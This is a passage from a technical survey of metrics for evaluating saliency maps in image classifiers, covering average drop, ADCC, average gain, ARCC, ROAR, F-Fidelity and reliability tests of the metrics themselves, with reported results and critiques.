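Broad maps have a second advantage because they black out less of the image. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, point out that blacking out much of an image by multiplication causes the same distribution shift as deletion. A map that shows nearly everything avoids this shift, so average drop can penalise a map for being small even if it marks exactly the pixels the model used.

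### ADCC, a combined score

Poppi and colleagues proposed to repair average drop by combining it with two other quantities. Coherency compares the map of the original image with a second map, which the same method produces for the masked image. It is the correlation between the two, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, on the view that a good method should mark the same parts when it sees only those parts. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it is near 1 for a map that highlights everything. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and average drop reversed so that high values are good:

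$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{AD}}}$$

For Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50, coherency was 0.978, complexity 0.440 and average drop 0.128, which gives an ADCC of 0.76. Because ADCC is a harmonic mean, it is close to zero if any one of its terms is. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no drop, but its complexity is almost 1, so the term 1 − complexity is almost zero. Its ADCC was 0.0001 (reported as 0.01 out of 100).

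The formula gives the three properties equal weight, which can decide the ranking. On both ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM had by far the largest average drop of the real methods (28.06 and 24.12, against 7.20 and 5.37 for Score-CAM). It still had the best ADCC because its maps were about half as complex.

Nieradzik and colleagues argue that ADCC must inherit the faults of two of its components, since complexity is lowest for an empty map and a meaningless map can easily have high coherency. The complexity argument is incomplete, because an empty map turns the image black, which should remove nearly all the model's confidence and push ADCC towards zero. The coherency argument is stronger, because a procedure that returned the same central spot for every picture, whatever the model, would have perfect coherency.

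*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) tested a baseline method that builds its maps from a network's real feature maps but weights them randomly. On ResNet-50 these maps had an ADCC of about 49, while the real methods scored from 77 to 79. A score of 60 is therefore weaker than it looks, because random weights already score about 49. The differences among the top methods were also tiny, with Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, scoring 78.77 and Grad-CAM 78.64.

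The baseline did better on Swin transformers, which compute attention within small windows of the image. When Cai took the maps from an early point in the last block, only two methods beat random weights on ADCC. Cai suggests that the methods' simple approximations work poorly with attention. Cai also doubts the two exceptions because they tend to highlight the foreground regardless of which class they are supposed to explain.

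Cai also reports the average drop in deletion, which masks the image with one minus the map. A large drop is supposed to show that the map found the critical parts. Fake-CAM would also score very well on this metric, because its reversed map blacks out all but one corner of the image.

### Average gain

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, responded to Fake-CAM by measuring the size of the rises that average increase merely counts. Average gain (AG) divides each rise by the room the confidence had left to grow:

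$$\text{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,o_i-p_i)}{1-p_i}$$

In the three-image example, only image 2 contributes. Its confidence rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, or 40 percent, so the average gain is 40/3, or 13.3 percent. Fake-CAM's rises are frequent but tiny, and Zhang and colleagues found that the new score exposes them. These are their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | AD (lower is better) | AI (higher is better) | AG (higher is better) |
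|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 56.7 | 26.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 |

Opti-CAM's strong result in the last row is to be expected, because the method searches for masks that raise the model's confidence, which is what the test measures. For each image, Opti-CAM, which is Zhang and colleagues' own method, adjusts the weights of the feature maps to make the class score of the masked image as high as possible. *Average Gain*, a documentation page for the Xplique software library, describes Opti-CAM as optimising the metric directly. On ResNet-50, Opti-CAM had the worst insertion and deletion scores of the seven real methods in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues reply that those tests favour small, compact maps.

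It is also unclear whether a saliency map should raise the network's confidence. Opti-CAM's masks did so on 93 percent of images. The masks may remove distractions, but they may also show what would make the network more confident instead of explaining its original confidence. Gupta and colleagues showed with their frog mask that a mask can create evidence for a class the network had rejected.

Dividing by the gap between the original confidence and 1 also makes the score very sensitive to small changes when the gap is small. A rise from 0.9990 to 0.9995 counts as a 50 percent gain, the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

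In Xu-Darme and colleagues' experiment, average gain was 0.00 for every method, so it could not separate Fake-CAM from the others. This may be because the model's output, as they describe it, was raw class scores, while average gain is meant for values between 0 and 1, according to Xplique.

Zhang and colleagues also treated boxes around the objects as saliency maps. With VGG-16, showing only the inside of the box gave an average drop of 67.2 percent, and showing only the outside gave 44.0 percent. By this measure, the background explains the predictions better than the object does. Average gain was low for both, at 2.3 and 2.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the object and explaining the classifier are different tasks. The network may well rely heavily on backgrounds, but the black around the object may also lower its confidence, and average drop cannot distinguish between these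 explanations.

### Naive maps that pass the combined score

In May 2026, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues showed in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that a slightly different fake also defeats ADCC. They tested three naive maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. One had random values, and another was all ones except for a single zero, as in Fake-CAM. The third, HalfCAM, was 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Its average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

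HalfCAM halves the photograph's brightness, and a good classifier can usually still recognise the result. The map never changes, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If the classifier's confidence stays the same, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75, and if confidence falls by a fifth, ADCC is still 0.71. The real methods that Poppi and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

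Real maps may have much the same effect by accident. Gradient maps can contain positive and negative values, with most pixels near zero, and rescaling such a map to run from 0 to 1 puts those pixels somewhere near 0.5. Uniform dimming would explain two of Xu-Darme and colleagues' results. Plain gradients had an average drop of only 2 percent, against 18 percent for Grad-CAM, and images masked with them were about half as far from the originals as images masked with a map that blacked out nearly everything.

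Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which replaces the average-drop term in ADCC with a ROAD score:

$$\text{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROAD}}}$$

Their version of ROAD removes 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the pixels. At each level, it subtracts the confidence left after removing the most relevant pixels from the confidence left after removing the least relevant ones. The score is the average of the four differences. Nearly all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied, so there is almost no order to test. All three naive maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

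ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth, which turns 0.1 into 0.75 and brightens almost the whole map, ROAD stayed at 0.71. ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 because of its other two terms. The printed ARCC formula needs an extra rule for negative ROAD scores, which a map can get by ranking pixels worse than chance. With a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD score of −0.4, the formula gives an ARCC of 6.

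To test the metrics against known correct maps, Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. This gave six classes, all with the same mix of backgrounds, so the networks could identify the class only from the shape. They reached about 99 percent accuracy. The correct map for each picture was the set of pixels belonging to the shape. The researchers ran ten attribution methods on four networks, measured how closely each map matched the correct one, and checked which metrics tracked that match.

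ARCC had the highest correlation with the correct answer. On FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time, ARCC and ROAD had about the same correlation. Average drop had the lowest correlation in both comparisons.

The result for average drop is convincing because it held on two different benchmarks. The case for preferring ARCC to plain ROAD is weaker. Many of the shapes are very small, which partly explains why a metric that penalises large maps agrees with the correct answer, and ARCC's advantage disappeared on the birds. The correct answer is also an approximation. A network might recognise a triangle from its corners, and a faithful map of the corners would then score lower for leaving out the rest. Nieradzik and colleagues had already made this point about using object outlines as ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that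 their pictures lack the variety of natural scenes.

The same paper uses ARCC to promote a new method, RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from several layers together. RefineCAM raised the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer Swin-Tiny. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to make a map sparser, which ARCC directly rewards, so some of the improvement may not come from greater faithfulness.

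### Comparing published scores

Average drop varies widely between papers even when the method, network and dataset are nominally the same. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and ImageNet, Chattopadhay and colleagues reported 46.56, Poppi and colleagues 66.42, Zhang and colleagues 14.2 and Cai 22.67. The choice of layer accounts for some of this. On ResNet-50, Cai found that a Grad-CAM variant called XGrad-CAM had an average drop of 40.03 at the last convolutional layer, but 13.84 just after that layer's normalisation and activation steps, where the two methods are identical.

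The definitions also vary. Nieradzik and colleagues leave out the division by $p$, which would give 6.7 percent in the three-image example. Domeniconi and colleagues print a formula that divides by $o$, which would give 11.1 percent. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for raising the resolution of a network's features, keeps every pixel with a positive map value at full brightness and blacks out the rest. Under that rule, any map that is positive everywhere has an average drop of zero.

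*JAFAR* still reported AD and AI, alongside average gain and ADCC. Cai did too, but warned that such scores can mislead and that Fake-CAM does nearly perfectly on several of them. Because of the flaw that Zhang and colleagues call "fundamental", Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out both scores in November 2026, but did not adopt average gain instead.

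## ROAR: removing pixels and retraining the model (2018 to 2019)

Deletion, insertion, average drop and average increase all suffer from distribution shift, because grey or black pixels work as missing information only if the network has learned to ignore them. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. They presented this test, ROAR, in the workshop paper *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018) and in its final form at NeurIPS in 2019.

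### The evidence for distribution shift

Hooker and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68 percent of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53 percent. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the class, but the original network could not use it.

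Distribution shift may not account for the whole 63-point gap. The original network may have depended on fine detail that random removal destroys, while the new ones learned to rely on coarser patterns. A later experiment in *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) makes this explanation less likely. Blacking out 10 percent of each picture in CIFAR-100 reduced a ResNet's accuracy from 73.23 to 41.81 percent. After further training on randomly masked pictures, the same network reached 72.97 percent on masked pictures and 73.10 percent on intact ones. The original drop was evidently due more to the network's lack of training on masked pictures than to the loss of information.

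The size of the problem depends on the model. In the same experiment, a vision transformer fell from 50.25 to 39.87 percent, while two text classifiers lost about 3 and 8 points when a tenth of the words were missing.

### The procedure

ROAR runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the intact images, and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-ranked 10 percent of pixels with the mean colour.
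3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are five networks, and average their accuracy.
5. Do the same with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels removed, and for each attribution method.

Lower accuracy after retraining means a better map. Hooker and colleagues added two controls that ignore the network, which an attribution method should at least beat. One ranks pixels at random, and the other uses a Sobel filter to rank them by how sharply the brightness changes around them, which picks out edges.

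The test requires a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, and two smaller collections, Food 101 and Birdsnap. They tested 18 rankings and made 540 altered datasets, half of them for a variant that keeps the top pixels. They trained five networks on each dataset, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Few others have the computing power for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs, and had to use the small pictures of CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet.

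### The 16-feature test

Before turning to photographs, Hooker and colleagues tried ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each example has 16 features, which they generated with the formula

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

The label is 1 if $z$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The lists $a$ and $d$ each hold 16 fixed numbers. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on $z$. The number $\eta$ is noise that affects all 16 features at once, and $\varepsilon$ is a little more noise.

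They fitted a linear model and removed features in three orders: the correct one, a random one, and the correct one reversed, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early even in the reversed order, so the worst possible ranking looked fairly good. With retraining, accuracy in the reversed order held until 75 percent of the features had been removed and the informative ones started to be removed too.

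The formula explains the misleading early fall. The shared noise is much larger than the signal, and a good linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it. Blanking those features leaves the noise in, but a retrained model learns to cancel it with the remaining features. The original model did rely on the 12 features, however. ROAR correctly identified the features that carry information about the label, but it did not measure which features the model used.

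### Results on photographs

These are the accuracies, in percent, after removing the top 90 percent of pixels and retraining:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
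| Squared SmoothGrad, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random order, and worse than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. Hooker and colleagues write that random removal did more damage at every level, but in their figures Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy slightly more than random removal on all three datasets when 10 percent of the pixels were removed (to 72.29 percent on ImageNet, compared with 72.65 for random).

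Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps without squaring them, takes 15 times as much computation as a single gradient map and usually did no better. On Birdsnap, it raised the retrained networks' accuracy for gradients from 56.08% to 65.02%, which is a worse score. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad lowered the retrained networks' accuracy sharply.

Other groups have also found that Integrated Gradients does badly on ROAR. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP. Grad-CAM did much better, but its maps are not necessarily more faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) argues that ROAR favours blurry maps.

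### Squaring the scores, and keeping pixels instead of removing them

Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so a pixel with a large negative score came last. Simonyan and colleagues had used absolute values for their gradient maps, so the gradient row in the table is not quite the method they proposed. Squaring the scores before ranking has the same effect as taking absolute values, and this change alone moved all three basic methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better. With 90 percent of ImageNet pixels removed, squaring improved Guided Backpropagation by 8.43 points and gradients by 5.45 points. Squaring and averaging together improved gradients by 56.97 points. Hooker and colleagues left the cause of the remaining gain as an open question.

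Hooker and colleagues also tried the opposite test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others with the mean colour, so higher accuracy is better. In the workshop version, the best and worst methods on ImageNet were only 7.08 points apart when 10 percent of the pixels were kept, compared with 59.6 points on ROAR when 90 percent were removed. They concluded that keep-and-retrain was a poor way to tell methods apart.

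One reason is that ImageNet photographs contain a lot of redundant information. A classifier retrained on a random tenth of the pixels reaches about 64 percent accuracy, compared with about 77 percent on the intact photographs, so a good method has little room to do better than random selection. There is more room on Birdsnap, where the classifier has to distinguish species of bird. A random tenth of the pixels gives only 37 percent on that dataset, and the attribution methods in the final paper range from 48 to 65 percent. The results of keep-and-retrain therefore depend partly on the dataset.

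The two tests together also suggest why the basic methods lost to a random order. Removing the top 90 percent of pixels is the same as keeping the lowest-ranked tenth, so the Birdsnap results show how much information sits at each end of a ranking:

| Ranking | Accuracy with top tenth kept | Accuracy with bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
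| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 62.59 | 59.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, on gradients | 55.32 | 12.40 |

For the three basic methods, the bottom tenth of pixels is almost as informative as the top tenth, and both are far more informative than a random tenth. This is probably because the bottom tenth holds the large negative scores, many of which lie on the bird. ROAR leaves these pixels in place, and the new network learns from them. Squaring moves them to the top of the ranking, where ROAR removes them. Integrated Gradients beats squared SmoothGrad when the tester keeps pixels but loses heavily when the tester removes them, so the ranking of methods also depends on the test.

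### Whether ROAR tests the right model

A saliency map describes one trained network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of other networks, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of their paper illustrated the problem with an example. Suppose that pictures of handwritten digits have a patch in the corner that reveals the label, and that a classifier has learned to use only the patch. A faithful map marks only the patch. ROAR removes the patch, the new network learns to read the digit, and accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that marked both the patch and the digit would score better, although the classifier never used the digit. The conference accepted the paper after a discussion described in the decision letter as extensive and controversial.

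Hooker and colleagues defend the test by arguing that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative for the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were useless to the network, in which case the map's bad score is justified, or the same information was available elsewhere in the picture. They argue that testing at several removal levels reveals this redundancy, because accuracy falls once the last copy of the information is removed.

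The first part of this defence works only as a rule of thumb. A fall in accuracy shows that the missing pixels held information that a retrained network could not get from the remaining pixels, but the original network may have used only some of that information. A program that outlined the main object in every photograph would probably do well on ROAR regardless of which classifier it was supposed to explain.

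The argument about redundancy fails in the reviewer's example. The classifier ignores the digit, so a faithful map scores the digit's pixels near zero, and they are among the last removed. The retrained model's accuracy then stays high until almost the whole picture is blank. Removing more pixels helps only if the map ranks every copy of the information highly, and a faithful map need not do that if the network uses just one copy.

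Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem for some simple models. Their appendix discusses the decision stump, a classifier that uses only one feature. If another feature carries the same information, a random order can get a better ROAR score than the best possible map. Computing new maps after each round of retraining would fix this, but it would have taken too much computation at their scale. They consider it unnecessary for deep networks, in which every pixel can contribute to the output. But some pixels may contribute almost nothing in practice. ImageNet photographs are also highly redundant, as the 63.53 percent accuracy on a random tenth of the pixels shows, and redundancy makes the test unreliable for stumps.

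*GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features, which fits the 16-feature test. This is useful to know, but checking whether a particular classifier relies on a corner patch requires a different test.

### F-Fidelity: one round of training for all methods

Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to keep the benefit of retraining while staying closer to the original network. They object that ROAR trains a separate network for each attribution method, and that this network can infer the class from the shape of the removed region. They instead fine-tune a copy of the original network on images with at most 10 percent of the pixels removed at random. The masks do not depend on any saliency map, so the same copy can be used for all methods.

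The test then has to stay within what the copy has practised. The tester takes the $s$ highest-ranked pixels of an image and removes a random selection of them. The share to remove is

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels in the image, $\alpha$ is normally 0.5, and $\beta$ is the limit used in training, normally 0.1. In an image of 10,000 pixels, the tester can therefore never remove more than 1,000. If $s$ is 1,000, half of the top pixels go, which is 500. If $s$ is 5,000, half would be 2,500, so the limit applies and only 1,000 go. The tester repeats the random selection 50 times and records how far accuracy falls. A second score does the same with the pixels outside the top $s$, where accuracy should hardly change.

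To check the test, Zheng and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into one attribution method's maps. This gave six versions, from clean maps to pure noise, which they assumed were in order of quality. They scored all six at 19 values of $s$, from 5 to 95 percent of the image, and compared the resulting ranking with the assumed one. The table shows the rank correlations for removing the most relevant pixels. Because of how they number the ranks, −1 is a perfect result. "Partial removal" means removing random selections of the top pixels without the extra training.

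| Pictures and maps | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps almost exactly backwards, giving noisier maps better scores. As with deletion, this is probably because removing scattered pixels does more damage than removing one compact region, and retraining may not change that. When Zheng and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels instead, all four tests ranked the maps perfectly.

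Most of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer pixels at random. Partial removal alone matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, and the extra training made a difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. The check is fairly easy because it compares good and spoiled versions of the same map, while users normally want to compare different methods, such as Grad-CAM and plain gradients. F-Fidelity scored Grad-CAM higher than plain gradients, but there was no known answer to check this result against.

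Under certain assumptions, F-Fidelity can also estimate how many pixels matter. Suppose an image has a decisive region of $c$ pixels and a map ranks them all first. Zheng and colleagues prove that the fall in accuracy grows with $s$ until $s$ reaches $c$. Beyond that, once the limit on removal applies, the fall shrinks because the random selection includes more and more irrelevant pixels. On coloured digits that filled 10 to 25 percent of the picture, the curves roughly followed this pattern, with a flat stretch near the true size. The proof assumes that all pixels in the decisive region matter equally, which is rarely true of a photograph.

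F-Fidelity runs faster than ROAR, taking 4,026 seconds to ROAR's 7,378 for two attribution methods on Tiny ImageNet. This comparison counts about one ROAR training run per method, so the difference grows with each method added. It would have been much larger if ROAR had been run as Hooker and colleagues ran it, with five networks trained at each of five levels of pixel removal.

The further-trained copy differs from the original network. On intact pictures, the vision transformer's accuracy fell from 50.25 to 46.91 percent after the extra training. Copies trained with larger random masks handled missing pixels better, but their predictions matched the original's less often. Zheng and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps for the two networks looked similar, but this is weak evidence that the networks are alike, since different networks can produce similar maps.

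### Negative scores and the case for keeping pixels

Yi Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute the poor results of Integrated Gradients and similar methods to ROAR itself. They argue that ROAR requires a map to show everything in the data that could help with the task, while a saliency map is only meant to show what one model used. Whatever the model did not use stays in the picture, and the new network learns from it.

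Pixels with negative scores make this worse. In a handwritten 7, the long stroke also looks like a 1, so a map for "7" may give the stroke a negative score. ROAR then removes the rest of the 7 and leaves the stroke. In a real 1, the stroke has a positive score and is removed. If the stroke originally appears equally often in 1s and 7s, it doesn't help tell them apart. After removal it appears only in 7s, so a new network can recognise every 7 from it. Yi Cai and colleagues prove that such shared features become more informative after removal, assuming ROAR removes them completely from one class and leaves them untouched in the other. The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) shows real examples, including a 9 that turns into a 4.

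A pixel that supports the correct class can still get a negative score. In the earlier picture, the scores were 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, and the probability of "cat" was 0.67. Revealing another patch raises the cat and dog scores to 2.5 each. The patch is evidence for "cat", but the probability of "cat" falls to 0.48, so a map based on probabilities gives the patch a negative score. A negative score on the object is therefore not necessarily a mistake in the map.

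Yi Cai and colleagues recommend going back to keep-and-retrain. They think Hooker and colleagues rejected it because of an unfair comparison. The squared methods rank pixels by absolute score and the basic ones by signed score, and mixing the two makes ROAR look better at separating methods than it is. Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results support this. The best and worst of the three basic methods are 3.6 points apart on ROAR and 3.4 on keep-and-retrain.

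The new experiments used three small image collections: the handwritten digits of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. These are the accuracies on the remaining tenth of the pixels, where lower is better for ROAR and higher is better for keep-and-retrain:

| Ranking | MNIST, ROAR | MNIST, keep | CIFAR-10, ROAR | CIFAR-10, keep | STL-10, ROAR | STL-10, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 78.62 | 78.62 | 63.34 | 63.34 | 60.19 | 60.19 |
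| Gradient | 88.93 | 94.38 | 74.05 | 72.58 | 62.16 | 60.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.30 | 97.34 | 84.16 | 83.45 | 65.85 | 62.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.02 | 98.99 | 79.54 | 83.86 | 60.66 | 71.99 |

On ROAR, every method again did worse than random. Integrated Gradients came last on MNIST but first of the three on STL-10. On keep-and-retrain, every method beat random and Integrated Gradients always came first, although its lead on CIFAR-10 was within the variation between runs.

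Keep-and-retrain also has a weakness, which the same table shows. Each ROAR figure is the score that the map would get on keep-and-retrain if its ranking were reversed. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the reversed gradient and SmoothGrad maps would score higher than the originals. On MNIST, a reversed Integrated Gradients map would score 97.02, higher than the original gradient map. A good score shows that a map puts informative pixels at the top, but the reversed map may do the same. The extended version suggests reading the two tests together and expecting higher accuracy from keeping the top pixels than from removing them. Gradients and SmoothGrad fail that check on two of the three datasets.

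Negative scores also cannot explain all of the results. Yi Cai and colleagues ran a version of the removal test that ranks pixels by absolute score and retrains only the network's last layer. On CIFAR-10, the three methods still did slightly worse than random, with accuracy between 19.65 and 20.30 percent, compared with 19.12 percent for a random order. The sign of the scores also cannot account for most of squared SmoothGrad's advantage on ROAR, because squaring alone produced only a small part of it in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

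Retraining only the last layer also saves time and answers some of the criticism about testing a different model. The earlier layers, which turn the pixels into features, stay exactly as they were in the network that the map explains. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the usual passes through them, this is about 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain, which makes ImageNet affordable. There, Yi Cai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of pixels missing, once for keeping the top pixels and once for removing pixels by absolute score. They used the area between the two curves as a combined score, and higher is better:

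| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Input×Gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and the smoothed version adds noise along the path from the baseline to the image. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50 but was close to useless on Swin-T, a transformer.

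Yi Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. Most of the path may run through regions where the output is flat, so the gradients there carry little information, or the straight path may miss interactions between inputs. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ is zero along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off that line, which may be why the smoothed version performs better.

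These explanations are plausible, but the reasoning behind the new tests is partly circular. Yi Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to win because of its theoretical properties, and they took its win on the small datasets as a sign that the tests work. When it lost on Swin-T, they looked for the fault in the attribution method itself. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because the tests filled in missing pixels with the same baseline it uses to measure each pixel's contribution.

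## The metrics tested against each other (2020)

The designers of a new metric have often judged it partly by how it ranked saliency methods, as Yi Cai and colleagues did when they expected Integrated Gradients to rank first. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) kept one model fixed and tested the metrics themselves, without assuming which method should come first. They borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test must give consistent results to be valid, though consistency alone doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

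### The experiment

The model was a small convolutional network that classified 86 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Tomsett and colleagues made maps for all 10,000 test pictures with four methods: gradients, Input×Gradient, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP that gives only positive scores). They also made maps with a Sobel edge filter, which does not use the network.

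They scored the maps with AOPC, the average fall in confidence, removing either the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) or the least relevant first (LeRF), up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They also used a test by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that changes only one pixel at a time:

$$F = \left\langle \text{corr}\left(R_i,\ f(x) - f(x_{(i)})\right) \right\rangle$$

Here $R_i$ is the map's score for pixel $i$, $x_{(i)}$ is the picture with only that pixel changed, corr is the Pearson correlation over the pixels, and angle brackets denote the average over all pictures. They tried two fills for every metric, the mean colour and random colours. They left out ROAR because it takes too much computation and can't score a single map.

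### How to measure a metric's reliability

Tomsett and colleagues test whether a metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every picture. They also test whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together from picture to picture, and whether two metrics applied to the same method's maps give good scores to the same pictures.

A method can have the best average even though the pictures disagree about which method is best. Suppose a tester records these falls in confidence, where higher is better:

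| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Method B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Method A wins on average because of two pictures, but B has the better map on the other three. Krippendorff's alpha detects this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often a method's place differs between two pictures, and $D_e$ is how often it would differ if chance alone decided the places. Method A comes first on two pictures and second on three, so its place differs in 6 of the 10 possible pairs of pictures. B's place also differs in 6 of 10, so $D_o$ is 0.6. The table contains five firsts and five seconds, and 25 of the 45 possible pairs of these places differ, so $D_e$ is 0.56. Alpha is therefore −0.08, about what random rankings would give.

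Alpha is a strict measure. If A had won on four of the five pictures, alpha would be only 0.28. For two methods and many pictures, alpha is close to $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of pictures on which one method beats the other. Researchers often call a measure unreliable if its alpha is below 0.65, and reaching 0.65 requires one method to win on about 90 percent of pictures.

### What Tomsett and colleagues found

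These are the values of alpha for the four attribution methods, without the edge filter:

| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel test | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Including the edge filter raised the highest value to 0.48, because the filter's rank varied less from picture to picture than the ranks of the real methods did. Every value is well below 0.65. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics will not rank maps consistently on new pictures.

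That conclusion applies to single pictures. In the two-method case, an alpha of 0.37 would mean that one method beats the other on about 80 percent of pictures, and averaging over 10,000 pictures would easily show which method is better. The averages in the experiment had very narrow margins of error. But someone who has to act on one map, such as a doctor looking at a scan, can't assume that the method with the best average gave the best map this time. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) uses the same statistic and tries to raise it by changing how the model is trained, although any gain applies to the retrained model.

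The fill also changed how the methods compared on average. Under MoRF, Input×Gradient came first with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. Deep Taylor decomposition tied with gradients under the mean colour but fell behind them under random colours.

The removal order made a larger difference. LeRF gave the same ranking with both fills, roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. Input×Gradient came last, and the edge filter scored best even though it does not use the network.

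Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. The same maps do worse under MoRF because painting the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the contrast but doesn't remove the edge.

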